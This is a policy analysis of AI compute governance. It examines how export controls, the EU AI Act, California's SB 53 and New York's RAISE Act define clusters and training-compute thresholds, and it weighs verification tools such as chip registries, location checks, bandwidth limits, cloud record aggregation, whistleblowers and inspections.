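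Entry 4A003.g covers equipment designed to connect separate computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes (10 gigabits) per second. That threshold is a fortieth of the speed of the network card for each GPU in a GB200 rack. But the entry exempts internal connections and "network access controllers", which arguably include ordinary network cards. Later versions raised the threshold to 2 gigabytes per second for each link in one direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) has since amended 4A003 again, and the current wording is in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*.

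It is unclear how these older categories fit a rack such as the GB200 NVL72. If the rack is one computer, its NVLink connections are internal, and all 72 GPUs count towards a single APP figure. If each of its 18 trays is a computer, the NVLink connections between trays are external.

The 2006 rule is also hard to apply to composable hardware. Under the rule, exporters must add up processors "specially designed to enhance performance by aggregation" if they share memory or use specially designed hardware to work together, but must not add up processors joined by connections "implemented by 'software'". Google's optical switches are specially designed hardware, but software controls which blocks they connect, so an exporter and a regulator could cite different parts of the rule and disagree about whether to add up the processors.

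To address later upgrades, the 2006 rule barred sellers from using the main licence exception for computers if they knew the buyer would use them to exceed the performance limit for the buyer's country. The exception also barred nationals of six countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using the exported computers remotely. This early restriction on remote access depended on nationality, regardless of how much computing power anyone used.

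### The A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its test for AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 GB/s or more, not counting links to memory.
- Its TPP was at least 4,800.

The link-speed test made some sense, because a chip with slow links is less useful in a large training system. But Nvidia could avoid the rule by reducing only the link speed. It designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers as alternatives to the A100 and H100. Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* reported in October 2023 that the H800 matched the H100's computing power at some settings used in AI work.

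| Chip | TPP | Link speed, both directions | Restricted in October 2022? | Restricted after October 2023 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |

An H800 would need about 4 seconds to send the 810-gigabyte gradient of a 405-billion-parameter model over its links, compared with 1.8 seconds for an H100. The H800's links are still four times as fast as the scale-out network in a GB200 system. Their lower speed mainly affects tensor parallelism, and developers can organise training to use less of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 H800s without tensor parallelism, though the same work might have been faster on H100s.

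In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old test with ones that did not include link speed. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a licence regardless of how fast its links were. A US official told Reuters that the government would also use performance density to prevent future workarounds.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of a chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a performance density of 7.5. If its maker sold the same silicon as two equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 3,000 but the same density. The strictest control in the 2023 rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so both halves would need a licence. This made it harder to avoid the rule by selling smaller chips that buyers could join.

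The 2022 rule was easy to avoid because it covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia could keep the feature that customers valued most and reduce the other. The US definitions of a cluster have a similar weakness because they also require hardware to meet every condition.

### How far do these cases apply today?

The 1990s controls are the closer precedent for rules that apply only above a cluster threshold, because in both cases a buyer can acquire parts without triggering the rule and join them later.

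But advanced AI chips are much easier to track than the processors of 2000. Processors for large computers were then mass-market goods, and seven to ten of the fastest added up to 28,000 MTOPS. A cluster at the executive order's threshold needs about 101,000 H100s. Few companies make advanced accelerators, and US export rules can require a licence for each powerful chip before anyone joins it to others. Many military programs of the 1990s ran on fairly small machines, whereas frontier training needs far more hardware.

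This advantage depends on who makes the chips. Huawei builds its own accelerators and the network that connects them, so US licensing has less influence over its systems. If more companies made competitive accelerators outside US control, the situation would be more like that of the 1990s.

The A800 and H800 show how a manufacturer responds when redesigning a product lets it keep a large market. A company facing only a reporting duty has less reason to redesign its data center, since slower links could cost it more than filing the report. But a cluster's owner can upgrade its network after an inspection, whereas buyers could not restore the links that Nvidia had reduced in the chips themselves.

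## Does counting the training run instead of the hardware solve the problem?

In law, a threshold on the training run removes the problem of defining a cluster, because it is based on operations rather than machines. If training a model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the total is the same whether the chips share one hall, sit on three campuses or belong to forty laboratories. Nobody has to decide whether a fibre link counts as "data center networking", and software that divides and rejoins the hardware during the run doesn't change the total.

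The European Union, California and New York have all adopted run thresholds.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
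| Includes generating training data? | Yes, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In Europe, the developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. A developer has to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Even if the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking the total as the model develops.

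Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law has no cluster definition like the one in the vetoed bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a state department will recommend changes to the law's scope each year, but only the legislature can make them.

New York dropped the cost test from its threshold after the governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, as well as some smaller models that developers had trained on the output of such a model. The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* keeps only the 10^26-operation test.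 The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A cost test would have been hard to apply to pooled hardware, because owners who contribute their own chips may have no bill to show.

### Training in stages

All three laws add later training to the original run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by calling the last part fine-tuning. When a developer averages or merges several sets of parameters, the Commission also counts the operations used to train each set towards the new model. If eight groups each perform 1.5 × 10^24 operations and then merge their results, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold.

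The total is less clear when a different company does the later training. The Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unconnected company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. Training has now used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second company added only 22% of the original amount, so it would not normally become a provider. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. If the second company works on the first one's behalf, its operations count towards the first company's total.

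The New York text counts the computing power used for "the original training run" and for any material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. So a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model has a frontier model but is arguably not a frontier developer.

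### Two estimates of one run

The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It describes two. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak rate and the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results. The architecture-based approach uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

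training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This formula suits dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, using the full parameter count would give too high a figure.

Covenant-72B, which participants at many sites trained over the internet, has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.75 × 10^23 FLOP

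Lidin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens, which adds 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1%. Rounded to two significant figures, as the Commission requires in notifications, the total is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The calculation would be the same if the model had been trained at a single site.

The hardware-based approach needs more information. On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each round. With eight B200s each, they had about 135 chips. In every round, each participant trained for 30 steps on batches of 192 texts of 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million tokens in all. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds. Each round had 20 minutes of computing, so the chips worked for about 6.6 million seconds. A B200's peak rate is about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits:

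135 × (6.6 × 10^6 s) × (2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × utilisation ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP × utilisation

The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. For Covenant-72B, that would give 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the first estimate and about the level at which the draft treaty would ban a run. At the 24% that the B200s achieved, the result is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The two methods agree at 24% partly because that figure and the number of rounds both come from the token count. Separate records from each participant's machines would make the hardware estimate an independent check.

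### Which operations count?

Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 participants were active in each round, but the validator program selected updates from an average of only 16.9. If the other participants did as much computation as the selected ones, the chips performed about 6.9 × 10^23 operations, 44% more than the formula gives. The true excess may be smaller, because some of the rejected updates may have been copies of other participants' work.

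The Commission's guidelines support arguments both for and against counting the rejected work. The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and a rejected update contributes nothing directly. The guidelines also exclude failed experiments. But if a developer generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to make the selection. Choosing 17 updates out of 24 is similar. For a run that came to 8 × 10^24 FLOP without the rejected work, an extra 44% would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, so whether the rejected work counts could decide whether the European threshold applies.

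Participants in the Covenant-72B run could receive overlapping data, and two machines that process the same text perform the operations twice. In one of its examples, the Commission treats 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens as training on about 10 trillion tokens. Steps that a site has to repeat after a crash are harder to classify. They appear in the hardware logs, but a developer who counts only the tokens behind the finished model leaves them out.

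Under the guidelines, recalculating activations to save memory doesn't count toward training compute. A full recalculation adds about a third to the arithmetic, so an estimate based on all the arithmetic the chips did could be about a third too high. This matters most for developers who are short of memory, including those who train a large model on few chips.

In reinforcement learning, the largest uncertainty is whether to count the computation that generates answers. Counting only the updates in the INTELLECT-2 run would record about a fifth of the total computation. The Commission's rule on generated data suggests that generating answers counts, even if they are later discarded. California and New York include "reinforcement learning" but don't specify whether that covers generating the answers.

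### Mixed chips and number formats

For a run on several types of chip, the Commission recommends averaging their peak rates, weighted by the number of each type. This can distort the result if utilisation differs between chip types. Suppose one site has 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and another has 500 B200s at 24%. Calculating each site separately and adding the results gives 6.7 × 10^17 operations per second. Multiplying the combined peak rate by the average utilisation per chip, about 35%, gives 7.3 × 10^17, which is 10% too high. That is within the 30% margin, but the error grows if the sites also work for different lengths of time. Separate calculations avoid the problem.

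The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. California and New York refer to "integer or floating-point operations" and don't adjust for format. An architecture-based estimate therefore stays the same if a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. A hardware-based estimate has to use the peak rate for the format the chips used. Using an H100's 16-bit rate for 8-bit training would miss half the operations if utilisation stayed the same. Many runs mix formats, so the developer also needs to know how much of the work used each format.

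### Who is the developer when many people own the chips?

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B. The real number may be higher, because Lidin and colleagues counted identifiers on a blockchain (a shared public record), and an identifier can pass from one participant to another. Each participant was supposed to have at least eight B200 GPUs, and some had more. A full hardware-based estimate would need records from every participant. The architecture-based approach needs only the model size and the token count, which a coordinator normally knows.

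The coordinator is also the most likely to have legal duties in Europe. When a consortium has several organisations develop a model and places it on the EU market, the Commission usually considers the coordinator to be the provider, but it decides case by case, and the provider might instead be the consortium itself. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute at the systemic-risk threshold. That is still more than 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose, so the question of who its provider is could arise. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties than providers of models with systemic risk, and free, openly licensed models are exempt from some of them.

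New York's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". Forty laboratories that together perform more than 10^26 operations could therefore count as one frontier developer, even if none of them crosses the threshold alone. Strangers who join an open network are less clearly acting in concert. A coordinator that owns no chips could also argue that it has not "used" the computing power of the participants who own them.

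A developer's duties also depend on its size. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing. They are frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates are companies under common control, which wouldn't normally include consortium members that only contribute chips. A consortium with little income could therefore train a frontier model and avoid most of the duties. It would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents, but the civil penalties listed in the amended law apply only to large developers. Accredited colleges in New York State are exempt when they do academic research, so some members could be outside the law altogether.

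Finding a responsible person would be hardest if a run had no coordinator. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which the participants' computers would assign the work and check one another's results. The European definition of a provider would not clearly apply until someone published the model under a name.

### Relying on the developer's own figures

The main weakness of run thresholds is that they rely on the developer's own estimate. In Europe, the developer chooses the method, makes the assumptions and decides whether the result requires a notification. The 30% margin adds uncertainty near the threshold, because an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

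New York's law gives officials even less to check. Developers must publish basic information about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts with a state office. That office can require more information, so it could ask for the training compute.

Hardware counts were meant to check such reports, because a company's known chips limit how large a run it could have performed. That limit doesn't hold if the company also used chips listed under another owner. Run thresholds therefore avoid the problem of pooled hardware in the legal definition, but officials face it again when they try to verify a report.

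### Audits, cloud records and whistleblowers

Auditors could do some of this work by comparing the two estimates. They would take the model size and token count from the developer's training records, and the chips and hours from bills or machine logs, and calculate the utilisation that would make both true:

implied utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × seconds × peak rate)

An implied utilisation well above 60% suggests that some hardware is missing from the records. A figure of 10% suggests that the chips did other work or that the developer left out some of the training. This comparison would reveal a large omission more reliably than a moderate one. If the true utilisation is 40% and the developer reports only half the tokens, the implied figure is 20%, which is still within the usual range.

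The Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and order them to withdraw a model from the market. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

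Cloud companies know which customers rented which chips and for how long, so their records don't depend on the developer's honesty. If a run uses several cloud companies, each has only part of the record. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, but they think customer checks and workload monitoring are developing too slowly. If a developer owns all its chips, there are no cloud records to check.

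In the Covenant-72B run, a validator program checked whether participants had done their assigned training. It tested whether an update improved the model more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. The check was meant to catch people who claimed rewards for training they hadn't done. A regulator worries more about developers who do more training than they report, and the test can't detect work that nobody submits.

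An engineer on such a project could know the model's size, the number of tokens and any sites missing from the official records. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists stronger whistleblower protection among SB 53's provisions. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState.

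## What would make hardware counts hold for pooled systems?

A regulator needs a reliable count of the chips used in training to check a developer's report of its training compute. Proposals for improving that count range from redefining "cluster" to redesigning the chips. A new legal definition can apply immediately to existing chips, while redesigned chips would take years to fill data centers.

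### Counting by owner or by job

The executive order's place test would have treated 120,000 H100s on three campuses as three clusters. A rule that counted all the chips belonging to one owner, or all the chips working on one job, would avoid this. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that organisations declare both what they own and how they use it. The ownership declaration would cover large clusters and "large, decentralized quantities of AI compute".

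The table applies each method to the four arrangements from the earlier comparison of rules.

| What the rule adds up | Single hall | Three campuses | Shared hall | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in one place | 120,000 | 40,000 per campus | 120,000 | 8 per laboratory |
| Chips with one owner | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 8 per laboratory |
| Chips working on one job | 120,000 | 120,000 | Up to 10,000 per tenant | 320 |

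Only the count by job matches what the hardware can currently train in all four cases, but an inspector needs operating records to make that count. A count by owner needs little more than the list of assets a company already keeps for its accounts. Baker and colleagues also consider ownership less sensitive than use, because a declaration of use would include model parameters and training code. A list of data centers could help an enemy choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

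The main objection to counting by owner is that the total includes chips that never train anything together. A company that answers users' questions from 30 small sites could have the same total as one with a single training hall. If a rule only requires reporting, the company can explain the difference by declaring how it uses its chips. For a licence requirement or a ban, counting by job is fairer.

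Lowering the limit for each site is a poor substitute for counting all the sites' hardware together. Baker and colleagues note that a small hidden use of declared chips and a small undeclared cluster could add up to a large violation, and they suggest halving the threshold for each. Halving works for two parts, but keeping forty laboratories below a combined 16 H100-equivalents would mean limiting each to 0.4 H100-equivalents.

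### A limit on memory

The draft treaty covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, however much memory they have. Rahman recommends a second limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster would have to register if it exceeded either limit. The memory limit would help because sets of chips with the same peak rate can hold models of very different sizes.

The table shows the largest number of chips that each limit allows without registration. It uses peak rates at 16 bits.

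| Chip | HBM per chip | Chips allowed by the compute limit | Chips allowed by the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| Google TPU v5p | 95 GB | 34 | 13 |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 17 | 40 |

The lower number applies, so the memory limit changes nothing for the H100 or the TPU v6e. It cuts the number by two-thirds for the A100, an older chip with a lot of memory for its speed. An inspector can apply the memory limit to chips already sold, because a list of chip models is enough to work out how much HBM they have.

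Rahman used a simulation to estimate how the limit would affect a developer who spreads an unreported run over many small sites. The largest model that fits at one unregistered site falls from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer needs about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and an unreported run of 10^25 FLOP costs about 50% more. These figures are extrapolations, because the experiments behind the simulation stop at 16 groups of chips and 16 billion parameters. Even if they are right, the limit doesn't prevent such a run, but it makes the developer use more sites, which means more purchases, buildings and staff, any of which could bring the run to a regulator's attention.

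Rahman expects little burden on lawful users, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of HBM. But when he discusses that burden, he mentions registration at 4,000 GB, which doesn't match the proposed limit of 1,280 GB. A laboratory with two servers of eight H200s each is within the compute limit, but its 2,256 GB of HBM would require registration at 1,280 GB and not at 4,000 GB.

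A more basic weakness is that the proposal counts only HBM and doesn't discuss pooled ordinary memory. It would have missed the 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory that let Yuan and colleagues train a 120-billion-parameter model on one H200. A count of all ordinary memory, however, would include database servers that have no accelerators. A drafter could instead count ordinary memory and CXL pools only where accelerators can use them, and count each pool's full capacity because software can reassign the memory.

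The omission may do little harm under the draft treaty. Extra memory mainly helps a small set of chips fine-tune a large model, and according to Rahman, the treaty would ban fine-tuning only above 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning a 120-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of that limit.

### Registering chips from factory to scrap

Counting chips by owner requires knowing who owns which chips. A registry would record this by giving every advanced chip its own identifier and having owners report when they acquired, transferred or scrapped it. This would help regulators find chips that a developer had left out of a report and check caps on countries and companies. However, it wouldn't show who rents the chips or whether the chips work together.

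*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries as feasible in the near term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. One reason is that fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced kinds of chips in 2023. Officials could register new chips as they leave the factory, but for chips already sold, they would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and customs data. The registry would therefore become more complete as owners replaced their older chips.

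Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, with a low burden on everyone else. The registry is particularly useful against distributed training because separated hardware is less efficient. A developer needs more chips to get the same result, which makes it harder to acquire them all without leaving a record.

### Checking where a chip is

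A registry shows where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. In the design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers most practical, a trusted computer called a landmark server sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2

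Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's signed reply four milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. That rules out China, but the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Slow networks make the possible area larger, and replies to several servers make it smaller. The method suits export rules that depend on the country, but it is far too coarse to show whether two neighbouring data halls belong to one cluster.

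The taxonomy cites an estimate that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. It also notes that the H100 already has a secure area that could run the check. Rahman is less optimistic about older hardware, since owners can't add such functions to chips that lack the necessary firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip).

The US Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the options: regular audits or inventories at the approved destination, certification by a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, location checks through landmark servers, and other mechanisms the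 department chooses. A later version passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

That version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the requirement as covering chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It arguably doesn't cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with the same owner for the same use.

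*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, November 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. By early December, House and Senate leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to put it in the final bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They also said that the text had changed little. Congress had not yet voted on the final bill, so the act was not law.

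Chip companies object to mandatory tracking on technical and commercial grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, industry executives say the requirements would discourage export deals, and trade groups expect Chinese competitors to benefit.

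The technical objection has become harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. A few weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland says can track the location of processors for US government audits. The announcement is better evidence that tracking is feasible than Foster's recollection, though it doesn't show how reliable the software is.

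On the commercial objection, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks could reduce the burden on lawful owners by letting them prove that their chips hadn't gone to a restricted buyer. That benefit depends on officials accepting the proof in place of other checks.

### Fixed sets and limits on traffic

Software can join a small cluster to others after an inspection. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a design called a "fixed set" to stop this in the chips themselves. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains it, someone authorises a group of chips, called a pod, in advance. Chips in the pod exchange data at full speed, but their links to all other chips are slow. The pod's size then limits how large a system with fast links can be, and an inspector's count stays valid until someone changes the authorisation.

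A related proposal, which came out of a request for comments by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 GB/s. Each GPU in a GB200 rack has a network card 50 times as fast as that. A legal text would have to specify whether the limit applies to the whole pod or to each chip. At 1 GB/s for the whole pod, the 810-gigabyte gradient of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 13.5 minutes to leave, but at 1 GB/s for each chip, a pod of 72 chips has a combined speed of 72 GB/s and the transfer takes 11 seconds.

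The burden on lawful users could be heavy. Climate researchers run simulations on thousands of linked chips, and developers licensed for a large training run would need a pod large enough for it. Cloud companies would lose some of the benefit of pooling, because they could no longer group accelerators freely. Operators also replace failed chips during a run, so someone would have to authorise each replacement or include spares in the pod from the start.

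Researchers disagree about whether such limits would prevent large training runs. Rahman expects a fixed set to block the communication that low-communication training depends on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that the long-term value of such limits is "increasingly questionable", because new training methods need much less bandwidth. Whether a limit would prevent training depends on how low it is. A limit of one gigabyte per second (8 gigabits per second) would make training less efficient but might not prevent it, since Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across regions with only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them. The taxonomy found no analysis of what limit would stop frontier training while still allowing other large computing jobs.

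No chip enforced a fixed set for regulators in 2026. Nvidia's fast links already connect a limited group of GPUs, but nothing restricts their traffic to chips outside the group. The taxonomy therefore rates limits built into chips as speculative, and limits on cluster size imposed by external equipment as near-term. The withdrawn US draft of March 2026 relied on software instead.

Chipmakers have little reason of their own to develop such limits. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends exempting chips with an agreed set of security features from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, similarly proposes expanding controls only for less secure chips, and lists fixed sets among the possible features. Either plan would apply to future sales, so chips already in data centers would keep their unrestricted links.

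A government could also limit the internet connections of places that might house chips. Rahman advises against this because the burden on the public would be extreme.

### Combining the records of several clouds

A regulator could see the size of a training run split between cloud companies by combining their billing records, without changing the hardware. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that every provider count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches certain fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

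At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If a customer rents 2.4 million hours from each of three providers, each provider's record shows about a third of the hours needed. A central body that received all three totals would see 7.2 million hours and could ask what the customer was doing. The total would still include hours spent answering users' questions, not just training.

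Software can help separate training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests were run under cooperative conditions, and accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers.

Customers may object that the totals reveal how much they spend on research. A central body could reduce this problem by receiving only identities and chip-hours, and asking for more when a total nears the threshold. Providers would also have to establish who their customers are. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the Remote Access Security Act to bring stricter identity checks (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The House has passed that bill, which would let the Commerce Department require licences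 for remote access to certain chips (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The November 2026 export rule covers some of the same access through controls on the chips themselves.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell officials about a site or a connection that no list includes. Rahman thinks whistleblowers would be especially useful against distributed training, because hundreds of small sites need more staff than one large hall does. A whistleblower programme works with all existing hardware and places almost no burden on anyone else.

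The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report export-control violations to the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Rahman compares it with a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, and it then went to the House. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists no action after 21 May.

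The act would cover a chip shipped to the wrong country but not an unreported training run on lawfully owned chips. Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised runs. He rates whistleblowing as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, because a foreign government's employees have more to fear and another country's laws cannot protect them. Baker and colleagues add that whether whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

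### Inspections at short notice

An inspector can count chips, compare them with a registry and read the operator's logs. Software can rearrange pooled hardware in minutes, so a visit at short notice is more likely than an announced one to show how the hardware is normally arranged.

The Chip Security Act doesn't guarantee such visits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the March 2026 text lists "periodic" audits as only one of several options. The word doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could presumably require them when it implements the act. As a precedent, Rahman cites the United States and Russia inspecting each other's nuclear sites, which he says happened 18 times a year.

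*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as deployable now but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A few inspectors could visit every data center with 100,000 chips, but they couldn't regularly visit every laboratory with eight. They would need a reason to inspect a particular small site, such as a whistleblower's report or a gap in the registry.

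### How ready are the mechanisms?

The table compares the measures, using the feasibility ratings from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and Rahman's effectiveness ratings. A dash means the source gives no separate rating.

| Measure | Chips already sold? | Readiness | Effect on private groups | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | Yes | – | Medium | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | Partly | Near-term | High | Medium |
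| Fixed sets built into chips | No | Speculative | – | – |
| Cloud billing records | Yes | Deployable | – | – |
| Customer identity checks | Yes | Near-term | – | – |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | – | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Yes | Deployable | Medium | Medium |

Baker and colleagues judge readiness in a similar way. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services) and need relatively little preparation. The other three rely on security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect these technical layers to remain unreliable until researchers solve a list of open problems.

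The interception devices, called network taps, could provide the most direct evidence of joint use, because they would record which chips exchange data. Inspectors could add some versions to existing hardware. But nobody has yet shown how to confirm from the traffic alone that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared. Sensors would serve a different purpose, checking whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

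Security features in chips could eventually measure training compute itself. The H100 already counts its operations and the data it exchanges, but Nvidia didn't design these counters to resist tampering. The taxonomy cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work had begun at the end of 2026, enough chips would have secure meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

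A simpler design might arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes chips that stop working when they have used up the allowance in a signed licence. The design was meant to be ready within a year, ideally as a firmware update for chips already sold. The first version would only switch chips on or off, so a regulator could use it to enforce a registry but not to find out how much compute one model received.

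Improving one mechanism may add little if another part stays weak. Baker and colleagues reason that someone hiding a violation will choose the place where detection is least likely. If officials would discover undeclared work in a known data center 90% of the time but an undeclared cluster only 30%, the chance of discovering a violation is closer to 30%. Their six layers are meant for thousands of chips running for several months. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below that scale, so their findings support thresholds aimed at large owners more than they support that limit.
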